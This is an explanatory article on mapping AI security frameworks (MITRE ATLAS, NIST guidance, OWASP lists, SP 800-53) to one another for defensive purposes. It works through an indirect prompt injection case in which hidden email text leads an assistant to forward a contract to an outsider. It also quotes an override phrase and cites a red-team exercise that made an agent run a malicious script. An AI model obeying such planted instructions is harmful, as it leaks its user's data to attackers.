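# Mapping AI security controls across frameworks: MITRE ATLAS, NIST guidance and OpenCRE

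## The documents being mapped and how they differ

A mapping between two security frameworks lists relationships between their numbered entries. A framework here is any document whose entries people map in this way, such as a standard, a guideline, a catalogue of safeguards or a list of risks. One line of a mapping might connect a method of attacking chatbots, from a catalogue of attacks, to a safeguard from a government catalogue. A security team that has seen the attack succeed in a test can use that line to find out what to put in place. An auditor can start with the safeguard and find the attacks it is relevant to.

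Most of the frameworks discussed below come from three publishers. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes the safeguard catalogue SP 800-53, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a framework for managing AI risk and another for managing cybersecurity risk. OWASP, an open community that works on software security, publishes short ranked lists of risks.

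NIST, MITRE and OWASP wrote for different readers and in response to different problems. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) reports that NIST acted after federal agencies struggled to govern AI, MITRE after real attacks such as the copying of models through their public interfaces, and OWASP after its forums received a flood of reports about manipulated chatbots. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* page lists seventeen overviews of AI security threats, four from OWASP itself and the rest from bodies that include the EU's cybersecurity agency, Germany's federal office for information security, the standards body ETSI and Microsoft.

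A company that deploys an AI system can rarely work from a single document. Suppose it sells an email assistant to a US federal agency. The agency has to select its safeguards from SP 800-53, so the company needs to describe its product in that catalogue's terms. The testers the company hires report their findings as ATLAS techniques, its developers work from an OWASP list, and its risk committee has adopted NIST's AI framework. Somebody then has to work out whether a problem described in one document's terms is already addressed in another's.

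NIST's newest documents use "SI", for super intelligence, to refer to the same systems that its older ones call "AI". The change follows an order from President Donald Trump. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that on 29 September 2026 he ordered US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

### ATLAS and its techniques

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a threat taxonomy, an organised list of what attackers do. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE describes the two as complementary in the readme for the ATLAS data, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

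In ATLAS, a *tactic* is an attacker's aim at some stage of an operation, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, and MITRE divides some techniques into *sub-techniques*. A *mitigation* is MITRE's short description of a countermeasure, with links to the techniques it addresses. A *case study* describes an attack, either a real incident or an exercise by researchers, as a series of steps that use techniques. Each record's identifier shows its type. For example, AML.TA0010 is the tactic Exfiltration, AML.T0051 is a technique, AML.T0051.001 is one of its sub-techniques, AML.M0024 is a mitigation and AML.CS0013 is a case study.

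Techniques are the entries people use most, because they let analysts describe unrelated incidents in the same terms. In February, MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that acts by itself through software tools). Its analysts mapped the attack patterns they found to ATLAS tactics and techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. They also looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on and which defenders can block to interrupt several attacks at once.

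In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, fourteen of the sixteen tactics reference an ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions are AI Model Access, in which the attacker gains a way to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares the attack on the model, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. MITRE had imported fourteen of the early catalogue's tactics from ATT&CK, according to its *October 2021* (2021) release notes.

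Entries with the same name can differ in content. The ATLAS text for Credential Access is generic and would fit any network. Its text for Defense Evasion is about avoiding AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors that use machine learning, while the ATT&CK tactic it references has no such restriction. The reference field holds only an ATT&CK identifier and a web link, so it doesn't show how the two entries relate. Technique references have the same gap. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), in which an attacker reads a victim's published research to learn what models it runs, points to the ATT&CK technique T1596. Its sub-techniques for preprint repositories and technical blogs also point to T1596, but its third sub-technique, for journals and conference proceedings, has no ATT&CK reference.

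Each technique record also has a list of platforms (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the wider enterprise) and a maturity level. The definitions of the levels appear in MITRE's *Updates* (2025):

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has shown it to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
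- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

An ATLAS identifier alone is not evidence that anyone has suffered the attack. Some entries, including the one about reading journals, are still marked Feasible in the maturity field, which MITRE added in September 2025. Two months earlier, the Coalition for Secure AI had reflected a common misunderstanding when it wrote that the catalogue documents more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments".

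In October 2021, ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. According to MITRE's notes, version 5.0.0, from September 2025, has 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. ATLAS has grown quickly since, partly because of attacks on agents, and MITRE now publishes a release every month. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a single MITRE project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, ten or more mitigations and at least twenty case studies.

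Counts of ATLAS techniques for 2026 differ. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a capture of MITRE's data file for release 2026.05, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The technique counts most likely differ because EC-Council includes sub-techniques, of which there would be about 69. Anyone who reports that a product covers half of ATLAS should therefore name the release and say whether sub-techniques count. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the enterprise network section of ATT&CK, the parent catalogue, which is about four times as many as in ATLAS.

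### Attack classes and ranked risks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. It draws largely on the research literature. MITRE groups techniques by the stage of the operation they serve, whereas NIST's index groups attack classes by the property the attacker violates: availability (the system stops working properly), integrity (it produces wrong or manipulated results) or privacy. Two further headings cover misuse and supply-chain attacks.

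The index is new in the 2025 edition and gives each class an identifier beginning with NISTAML. Vassilev, the lead author, said in a presentation that it allows precise references to individual attacks and should help companies build products that check compliance. Both uses depend on stable identifiers, but the index assigns them inconsistently. Model Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. Indirect Prompt Injection also appears under three headings but has the same identifier under each. Counting names therefore gives a different total from counting identifiers. Since June 2025, the status page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins.

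On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to E2025 under a new number, SP 2400-102. The draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Comments close on 18 December, so E2025 is still the latest final edition.

OWASP's lists are much shorter, by design. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* covers software built around large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and its entries run from LLM01:2025 to LLM10:2025. A companion list for agentic applications uses the prefix ASI. Each entry covers one risk under a single number, describing the weakness, giving examples of what can go wrong and suggesting ways to prevent it. The number is also a rank, which neither ATLAS nor AI 100-2 provides, so a developer with limited time can see where to begin. Because there are only ten headings, a single OWASP risk can cover several attacks that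 MITRE or NIST would list separately.

### Controls and outcomes

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards that an organisation puts in place. Revision 5 contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements (optional additions that strengthen a control) in twenty families, such as Access Control (AC) and System and Information Integrity (SI). NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems of every kind. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which inputs to check or how often to review accounts, so two organisations can implement the same control differently. NIST is preparing overlays, which select and tailor these controls for AI systems.

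NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) 1.0, published in 2023, lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should reach by whatever safeguards it chooses. NIST calls these outcomes subcategories and groups them under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They extend well beyond security to matters such as fairness and accountability. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, has the same kind of outcomes for cybersecurity in general. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the CSF's six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

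Controls and outcomes are often worded similarly, but they require different evidence. To show that a control is in place, an organisation points to a setting, a procedure or a piece of software and shows that it works as described. To show that it has achieved an outcome, it has to argue that everything it does adds up to the result. Several combinations of controls might achieve the same outcome, and an organisation can have a sensible-looking control running and still miss the outcome. Techniques and attack classes require evidence that an attacker can carry them out, and a ranked risk involves a judgement about how much it matters.

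### One attack and its entries

The differences are easier to see in an example. An office worker uses an assistant built on a language model that can read the worker's mailbox, search files and send messages. An attacker sends the worker an ordinary-looking email containing instructions in white text on a white background, which the worker never sees. They direct any assistant reading the email to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. The next morning the worker asks for a summary of new mail, and the assistant passes every message to the model.

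Many of these systems process instructions and data together, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains, so the model may treat the attacker's text as trusted instructions when it should only be summarising it. The assistant then finds the contract and sends it. The attacker has stolen no password and run no malicious program, and the assistant has used only permissions that the worker gave it. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS, lists sending emails among the ways attackers can misuse an agent's tools.

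Each framework has at least one entry that bears on this attack.

| Framework | Entry | Kind | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection (sub-technique AML.T0051.001, Indirect) | Technique | An attacker crafts input that makes a language model act in unintended ways; in the indirect form, the input arrives through data that the model reads |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | Attack class | An attacker plants instructions in outside content that the system will take in |
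| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 | LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection | Ranked risk | Input from a user or from outside content changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Ranked risk | An attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do |
| SP 800-53 Revision 5 | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Control | The organisation checks that the inputs it has specified are valid |
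| SP 800-53 Revision 5 | AC-6, Least Privilege | Control | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access that their tasks need |
| AI RMF 1.0 | MEASURE 2.7 | Outcome | The organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of the AI system |
| CSF 2.0 | PR.AA-05 | Outcome | The organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions, following least privilege and separation of duties |

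Even the entries about attacks are organized differently. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry is broad enough to include a user who types a malicious prompt straight into a chatbot. The office worker's case fits better under the *Indirect* sub-technique, which covers prompts that reach the model through a separate channel, such as text from a database or website, and that may be invisible to the user. In ATLAS, then, indirect injection is a part of prompt injection, while NIST's index lists the two as separate classes, NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018. OWASP puts both under LLM01:2025 and gives neither its own number.

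Mapping an attack to a technique rather than its sub-technique changes what a reader learns. In PromptRiskDB's copies of the ATLAS records, LLM Prompt Injection has the maturity level Realized, while its sub-technique Indirect has only Demonstrated. A risk analyst who files the email attack under the parent technique will conclude that criminals already do this, but under the sub-technique, only that researchers have shown it can work. PromptRiskDB shows one such demonstration for the sub-technique, a February 2026 exercise in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid a prompt in a webpage and got OpenClaw to run a malicious script.

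The harm came after the injection, when the assistant sent the contract. MITRE has a separate technique for that step, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. NIST's index has a class for compromising connected resources, and OWASP has a risk named Excessive Agency (LLM06:2025) for systems with more permissions or freedom to act than they need. Which entry fits the attack depends on whether one is classifying the injection or the leak of the contract.

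With the controls, the mismatch is one of kind. SI-10 and AC-6 are both relevant to the attack, but in ways that have little in common. SI-10 applies to any input to any information system, and it works best where the organisation can specify valid input in advance, such as a date or an account number. Invalid input is hard to define for an email, which can contain any sentence. AC-6 would not stop the model from obeying the hidden passage, but it would limit the damage if it meant that an assistant that summarises mail had no permission to send any.

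MEASURE 2.7 is broader still. It covers every attack on the AI system and more, since resilience also includes recovery from accidents. It is also about evaluation, so a company that tests its assistant, finds that the hidden email works and records this has met its wording, even though the assistant is as easy to hijack as before. The decision to fix the problem falls under a different function, Manage.

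All of these entries are in some sense about the same thing, and a spreadsheet could put them in one row, but whoever draws up the mapping has to define first what sharing a row means. It could mean only that AML.T0051.001 and SI-10 both concern untrusted input, which is true but not very useful. It could also mean that an organisation with SI-10 in place has stopped the attack, which would be very useful but is probably false for an assistant that reads free text.

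## How a relationship between two entries is stated

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which NIST published in February 2024, gives a method for defining how two entries are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan observe that many existing mappings leave this relationship undefined. For example, a mapping might pair an Identity Governance control from one standard with AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53. The reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one is a part or a prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap, and still has to read both documents.

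The method in NIST IR 8477 adds a few steps to whatever process mappers already follow. They write down what the mapping is for, choose a relationship style, use it to compare the entries and record a reason for each judgement.

### Recording the purpose

Scarfone and colleagues list five assumptions to settle before comparing entries: who will use the mapping, why they would want it, which kinds of entry it connects, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can state most of these. The company with the email assistant might write, "Our engineers need to know which SP 800-53 controls would make the ATLAS techniques in the test report less likely to succeed." An auditor who wants to know which attacks to try against a given control needs a different sentence and probably a different mapping.

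Choosing which entries to map also means choosing a level of detail. Mapping to the twenty families of SP 800-53 is quick, but knowing that prompt injection relates to System and Information Integrity doesn't help much. Mapping to every control enhancement may take more time than the result is worth. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping that included every tenuous one would be too large to use. That limit matters a good deal for attacks on AI systems, since almost any control, from staff training to logging, has some bearing on them.

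### The relationship styles

A relationship style is a fixed convention for what a row of the mapping means. NIST defines four and lets mappers devise their own if none fits.

| Style | What a row asserts | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The two entries are related | None |
| Supportive relationship | One entry helps to achieve the other | Supports; is supported by; identical; equivalent; contrary; no relationship |
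| Set-theory relationship | How far the content of the two entries coincides | Subset of; intersects with; equal; superset of; no relationship |
| Structural relationship | One entry sits under the other in a hierarchy | Parent-child |

The table lists the styles roughly from most subjective to most objective. Nothing constrains a mapper's judgement that two entries are "related", whereas a structural mapping only copies a hierarchy already in the document, such as the CSF's functions, categories and subcategories.

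A crosswalk is useful for pointing readers to further reading, for linking two documents whose entries are only weakly related, and for projects with little time. A working group can also use one as a first draft and refine it later. MITRE's references from ATLAS to ATT&CK amount to a crosswalk.

In the supportive style, A supports B when someone can apply A, alone or together with other things, to achieve B "in whole or in part". *Identical* means the same words, *equivalent* means the same meaning in different words, and *contrary* means that parts of the two entries contradict each other. A mapper can add a property to "supports" or "is supported by":

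- *Example of*: A is one way of achieving B, but there are others.
- *Integral to*: A is a component of B, and nobody can achieve B without it.
- *Precedes*: A has to be in place before B but isn't part of it.

NIST's own projects provide examples. A certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that devices use to prove their identity, supports the CSF outcome about managing identities and credentials as an *example of* how to achieve it. An identity governance product supports both AC-2, which it is *integral to*, and AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), which it *precedes*. Because the definition includes "in whole or in part", readers can't determine from these rows how much A contributes.

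The set-theory style treats each entry as a set of contents. If A is a subset of B, B includes everything in A and more. If A and B intersect, they share some content, but each also has content the other lacks. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this style for similar documents, such as two versions of a standard, and for cases where few pairs merely intersect.

NIST gives a table for automatically converting set-theory rows into supportive ones. "Equal" becomes "equivalent", and "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)". "Intersects with" has no automatic conversion because it doesn't specify what the overlap consists of. The subset rule works when the subset is a part of the larger entry, as when control A is one of several things that control B requires. It fails when the subset is a kind of the larger entry, which is the usual case in a list of attacks. Indirect prompt injection is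 a subset of prompt injection, but an attacker can also inject a prompt directly, so the indirect form isn't integral to prompt injection. "Example of" would be the right property. Scarfone and colleagues warn that converters should consider the original mapping's context, and a program that ignored it here would produce false rows.

### Wording, meaning and effect

Each set-theory judgement also needs a rationale, meaning the basis on which the mapper compared the entries. The mapper can compare them word for word (*syntactic*), by meaning (*semantic*), or by what happens when people carry them out (*functional*).

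The relationship between two entries can depend on whether their wording or their meaning is compared. Under outcome PR.AC-1 in the older CSF 1.1, an organisation manages identities and credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes". PR.AC-P1, its counterpart in NIST's Privacy Framework, is the same except that the phrase is "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". Compared by wording, the two only intersect, because each contains a word the other lacks. They are equal in meaning if "users" in one document are the same people as "individuals" in the other. If users were only some of the individuals, PR.AC-1 would be a subset of PR.AC-P1. NIST's published mapping lists the two as equal on semantic grounds.

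Two entries can also differ in meaning but overlap in effect. Suppose one framework calls for encrypting laptop disks, and another calls for data on a lost laptop to be unreadable to whoever finds it. The entries differ in meaning because the first describes a method and the second a result. But encrypting the disks achieves part of that result, and a functional comparison would show this overlap. A set-theory relationship is therefore ambiguous without its rationale, and a mapper may record several rows for one pair, each with a different rationale.

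### Submitting a mapping to NIST

NIST collects mappings made this way through its National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. Each submission compares a *focal document* with a *reference document*. According to *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), the focal document is always a NIST publication, while the reference document can come from anyone. The programme could therefore accept a mapping between ATLAS and SP 800-53, but not one between an OWASP list and ATLAS.

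*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024), the companion guide for people who submit mappings, whom NIST calls developers, describes the procedure. The developer downloads a template with a row for every entry in the focal document. Templates exist for all four styles except the structural one. Every row needs the focal entry's identifier and text and the reference entry's identifier. A set-theory row also needs a rationale and a relationship, and a supportive row needs a relationship type. Comments are optional, but NIST strongly encourages developers to use them to explain their judgements. The developer must also name the version of the reference document and declare whether the mapping covers all of its entries.

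The guide forbids colons in reference identifiers, so a developer who mapped OWASP's LLM01:2025 to SP 800-53 would have to change the OWASP identifier. Formatting rules like this can matter to anyone who later matches identifiers by computer.

The developer posts the finished file on a public website. NIST screens it, opens a 30-day public review and then lists the final version in the OLIR Catalog. NIST also publishes mappings through its Cybersecurity and Privacy Reference Tool, where users can browse many of the focal documents and download them as spreadsheets or JSON. NIST doesn't necessarily agree with every row of a mapping it lists. If a third party maps a non-NIST document, Keller and colleagues class the result as *unilateral*, meaning NIST has not validated the developer's assertions. A mapping of ATLAS by MITRE would be unilateral.

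The direction of a relationship needs care, because the template has no separate field for it and the two guides illustrate it differently. Barrett and colleagues define the set-theory relationship as that of the reference entry compared with the focal entry. In their supportive example, the row for the certificate authority, "supports" likewise means that the reference entry supports the focal one. But in the set-theory table that Scarfone and colleagues reproduce, the focal entry is the subject. For example, the CSF's PR.AC-2, on physical access to assets, is a "superset of" the Privacy Framework's narrower outcome on access to data and devices. A reader who applied Barrett and colleagues' definition to that row would wrongly conclude that the Privacy Framework outcome is the broader one.

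Developers can also score the strength of a relationship from 0 to 10. Equal entries get 10 and unrelated ones get 0. If one entry contains the other or the two intersect, they get 7 to 9 when they are much more similar than different, 4 to 6 when they are about as similar as different, and 1 to 3 when they are mostly different. The score should be "N/A" if the documents are at very different levels of abstraction. NIST prescribes no method for estimating the score and calls for expert judgement, so mappers can disagree.

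Barrett and colleagues also give developers two instructions that conflict. The first is to choose the strictest ground that applies, with wording the strictest and effect the least strict. The second is to choose the ground and relationship that give the highest strength score. For PR.AC-1 and its privacy counterpart, comparing the wording gives "intersects with" and a score of at most 9, while comparing the meaning gives "equal" and a score of 10. A high score therefore partly reflects the mapper's choice of ground.

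### LLM01 and AML.T0051

OWASP's Prompt Injection risk and the ATLAS technique LLM Prompt Injection appear to describe the same thing. To compare them, the mapper first has to decide which parts of each entry count. The OWASP entry includes advice on prevention, while MITRE keeps its mitigations in separate records, so counting the advice would make the entries differ for a reason unrelated to prompt injection. If the purpose is to help developers file testers' ATLAS findings under the right OWASP risk, the mapper should compare the events that each entry covers.

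Both entries cover direct and indirect injection, but AML.T0051 requires an attacker who crafts the input, while LLM01:2025 covers input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether or not anyone meant to cause the change. If a colleague forwards the office worker a training handout with the line "ignore the previous instructions and start again", and the assistant obeys, the event falls under LLM01:2025 but not AML.T0051. Every event under the ATLAS technique also falls under the OWASP risk, so AML.T0051 is a subset of LLM01:2025 on semantic grounds.

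A comparison of wording would give only "intersects with", since the two texts share some phrases. A functional comparison could arguably give "equal", because in every case the model ends up doing something its operator didn't intend. The semantic answer is the most useful for this purpose, because the developers can see from it that they can file every AML.T0051 finding under LLM01:2025, but shouldn't assume that every LLM01:2025 problem in their records involved an attacker.

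The judgement applies only to the edition whose year appears in the identifier. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the LLM list on 3 August, with updated rankings and broader coverage of threats, so a mapper can't carry the row over to that edition without comparing the entries again.

### AML.T0051 and SI-10

The engineers now want to know what to do about the finding, and SI-10, Information Input Validation, is a natural candidate. The set-theory style gives a misleading result here. The members of AML.T0051 are things attackers do, such as hiding white text in an email, while the members of SI-10 are things defenders do, such as rejecting a date in the wrong format. The two sets have no members in common, so the correct value is "no relationship". An engineer who read that would wrongly conclude that input validation has no bearing on prompt injection.

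Between two controls, "intersects with" means that an organisation which has implemented one has already done part of the other. If a mapper used the label in this row because both entries mention input, a reader who applied the same meaning would think that SI-10 had dealt with part of the attack, which the shared subject doesn't show.

The supportive style doesn't fit as it stands either, because SI-10 does not help anyone achieve a prompt injection. NIST defines "contrary", which sounds closer, as a contradiction between the contents of two entries, such as two rules that an organisation can't follow at once. That doesn't apply here, because an organisation can have SI-10 in place and still suffer a prompt injection.

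Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their approach, which provides no way to map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures. They invite mappers who need a new style to contact NIST first, because each additional style makes mappings harder to link.

The mapper can keep the supportive style by replacing the attack with a goal, such as "The assistant does not act on instructions in the messages it reads". That is an outcome, which SI-10 can support. The property would be "example of", since there are other ways to work towards the goal. But the mapper would have written that outcome, and it has no identifier in ATLAS. The engineers also would not learn from the row how much SI-10 helps, which is probably not much for free text.

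In the OLIR programme as it stands, the pair could go in as a crosswalk, with a comment to carry what the style leaves out. The two finished rows might look like this:

| Field | OWASP and ATLAS | ATLAS and SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | File test findings under the right OWASP risk | Find controls that make a technique less likely to succeed |
| Entries | AML.T0051 and LLM01:2025 | AML.T0051 and SI-10 |
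| Style | Set-theory relationship | Concept crosswalk |
| Rationale | Semantic | None |
| Relationship | AML.T0051 is a subset of LLM01:2025 | Related |
| Strength | 8 | N/A |
| Comment | The OWASP risk also covers accidental input | The control works for input with a definable format and does little for free text |

The 8 is a judgement, and another mapper could defend a 7 or a 9. In the second row, nearly all the useful information is in the comment, which software that compares only identifiers and relationship values would ignore.

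### What published AI crosswalks record

NIST's own crosswalks for the AI RMF use the loosest style. They are tables that set the framework's provisions beside those of another document, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, with no column for the type of relationship. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use the table to find which clauses to read alongside an AI RMF outcome. It then has to work out from the two texts whether meeting those clauses achieves the whole outcome or only part of it.

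On 1 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a crosswalk to connect its guidance on generative AI with established security, risk and compliance frameworks. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. On the release page, OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find controls for a given risk and to assess gaps in coverage, but doesn't define what it means for a vulnerability to be mapped to a control.

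The readme for an earlier version, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, is more explicit. That version covered 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, and each file was meant to show "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y". Each row therefore has a direction, from control to vulnerability, and a verb, "address", which a bare crosswalk lacks. The reports its software generates also include notes on individual controls.

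"Address" is a broad verb. It could mean that a control stops the attack, makes it harder, limits the damage or helps someone notice it afterwards. For the hijacked email assistant, SI-10 and AC-6 both "address" LLM01:2025, but SI-10 is aimed at the injection and AC-6 at the damage that follows. If the rows contain only the verb, they don't help an engineer with the budget for one of these controls decide which to choose.

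The same question also has to cover frameworks that are not lists of controls, such as ATLAS, whose file the readme describes as a mapping of adversarial techniques. A technique doesn't address a vulnerability. The set-theory comparison found that AML.T0051 is a narrower description of LLM01:2025. SI-10, by contrast, is a partial defence against it. A reader who sees both listed as controls that address the risk has to know the frameworks well enough to tell the technique from the control.

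Fifty-one vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 combinations, and each may involve several entries. Judging every pair of entries on meaning or effect would be a lot of work for a volunteer project, so there is a case for using a crosswalk, which NIST recommends when resources are short. But adding the missing detail later would require an expert to compare every pair again, whereas anyone can reduce a detailed mapping to a crosswalk by deleting columns.

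At least one publisher has applied the set-theory style to AI guidance. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) follows IR 8477 in comparing NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, with a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The extra columns can record that mappers looked for a match and found none. In an earlier version, for a row of the profile that covers such matters as offensive output, unreliable decisions and new security vulnerabilities, the mappers entered "functional" as the rationale and "no relationship" as the result, and noted that no control in their catalogue applied. A company that relies on the catalogue can see that it needs to look elsewhere for controls on these matters. In an OLIR template, developers leave the row blank when a focal entry has no counterpart, so a reader can't tell whether anyone examined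 the entry.

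## From an attack technique to a security control

The set-theory style doesn't work for pairs such as AML.T0051 and SI-10, so people who map attacks to safeguards usually record that a control may prevent an attacker from carrying out a technique. This follows earlier practice for ordinary computer networks.

### The ATT&CK precedent

SP 800-53 doesn't link its controls to attackers' methods, so any organisation that wanted those links had to work them out alone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with partner organisations, mapped ATT&CK techniques to the controls. Its *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* page gives the aim as doing this baseline work once, so that organisations can spend their time on the threats in their own environment. AttackIQ, the Center for Internet Security and JPMorgan Chase took part, and the first release had over 6,300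 individual mappings, according to MITRE.

ATT&CK, like ATLAS, has its own mitigations, which the Center's analysts used to link techniques to controls. They read a mitigation, then each technique and sub-technique under it, and looked for controls that fitted both. For example, the mitigation Credential Access Protection applies to OS Credential Dumping (T1003), in which an attacker copies login details out of an operating system. The analysts mapped T1003 to six controls: AC-3, AC-4, CM-2, CM-6, RA-5 and SI-4. They assessed its sub-technique for one Windows process separately and chose the same six.

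An analyst who searches a catalogue of more than a thousand entries for controls against a technique has too many candidates. Identifying a mitigation first narrows them to one kind of defence, but the analyst will probably miss any control that matches no listed mitigation.

The resulting mapping is many-to-many, so one technique can have several controls, and a broad control such as AC-3 (Access Enforcement) applies to many techniques. A reader can't tell from the six rows for T1003 whether an organisation needs all six controls or any one would be enough. A row means only that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding, and the Center didn't grade how likely that is.

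The mapping also leaves out a good deal on purpose. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* includes eleven of the catalogue's twenty families and gives several rules:

- Controls that consist of policies and procedures are out, along with whole families such as Awareness and Training.
- Controls that only monitor are out, because they detect an attack without preventing it. Vulnerability scanning is in, because a team can fix what it finds.
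- Control enhancements are out.
- Techniques that attackers use only before they get into a system, such as researching the victim, are out.

The monitoring rule is hard to apply consistently. SI-4, System Monitoring, is one of the six controls for credential dumping, while the entire Audit and Accountability family is out of scope. A missing row between a technique and an audit control therefore means that the analysts never considered the pair, not that they found the control useless.

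### Mitigations in ATLAS

ATLAS provides the first half of this route by linking mitigations to techniques, and each link includes a sentence on what the mitigation does in that case. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry for AML.T0051, the linked mitigations include AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which can help a team notice that someone has submitted an unsafe prompt, and Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), which check a model's inputs and outputs.

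Logging would fail the Center's test because it only detects attacks. MITRE counts it as a mitigation in ATLAS and adds that it can discourage attackers who want to stay unnoticed, an effect the Center's rules expressly exclude. "Mitigation" in ATLAS is therefore a broader term than "mapped" in the Center's work.

An engineer can learn from the one-sentence note on each link which stage of an attack the mitigation is for. Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0026) applies least privilege to agents, and PromptRiskDB shows it linked to AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), the technique of making an agent use its tools for the attacker. According to the note on that link, the mitigation limits the abuse of tools if the agent is compromised, so it starts to help once the injection has worked.

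Some of the newer mitigations closely fit the email attack. One of them, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030), applies once untrusted data, such as an email from a stranger, has entered the model's context. MITRE recommends that developers then consider blocking automatic tool use or asking the user to confirm it.

ATLAS links attack techniques to mitigations, but its mitigation records have no field for SP 800-53 controls. The records give the life-cycle phase, the category and sometimes an ATT&CK counterpart. Encrypt Sensitive Information (AML.M0012) has an ATT&CK reference, so an analyst could start from the Center's work. The mitigations for guardrails, agent permissions and untrusted data have no such reference, so an analyst has to choose controls for them from scratch.

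Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, connects defences to attacks through the digital objects that both involve, such as files and processes. This doesn't yet help much with agents. In August 2026, the D3FEND page for *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the technique of planting content where an agent's tool will retrieve it, had no such objects defined and therefore no inferred defences.

### SAFE-AI

In April 2025, MITRE researchers connected ATLAS to SP 800-53 in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025). *SAFE-AI* is written for people who secure and assess federal systems. They already know the SP 800-53 catalogue but may not know what to look for when a system contains a model.

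They divide a system into four elements:

- *Environment*: the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage.
- *AI Platform*: the application, the AI software and the operating system.
- *AI Model*: the program that turns inputs into outputs.
- *AI Data*: the data used for training and tuning.

They then list forty threats. For each one they describe the concern, name controls for each element, state the residual risk (what remains after the organisation applies the controls) and give a related ATLAS identifier. The controls differ by element. Against the loss of a model, for instance, they name nine controls for the model but only AC-6 for the data.

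Across all forty threats, they identify 100 controls as potentially affected by AI, less than a tenth of the catalogue. They recommend including these in the security plan of any AI-enabled system, sometimes with a modified description. Eleven of the 100 are control enhancements, and another sixteen are base controls from families that the Center left out of its ATT&CK mapping, such as AU-6 (Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting) and PM-12 (Insider Threat Program). The two MITRE projects selected controls from the same catalogue differently, so their totals aren't comparable.

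The row for indirect prompt injection is the one that the company with the email assistant needs.

| Field | Content, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Concern | The AI component takes in a malicious prompt from a separate data source during normal operation, perhaps without the user ever knowing |
| Controls for the environment | None |
| Controls for the AI platform | AC-6, AU-6, CM-5, SI-3, SI-4, SI-10 |
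| Controls for the AI model | None |
| Controls for the AI data | None |
| Residual risk | Prompts can come from any source the organisation doesn't control, and attackers may exploit unknown flaws in how the component responds |
| Related ATLAS technique | AML.T0051 |

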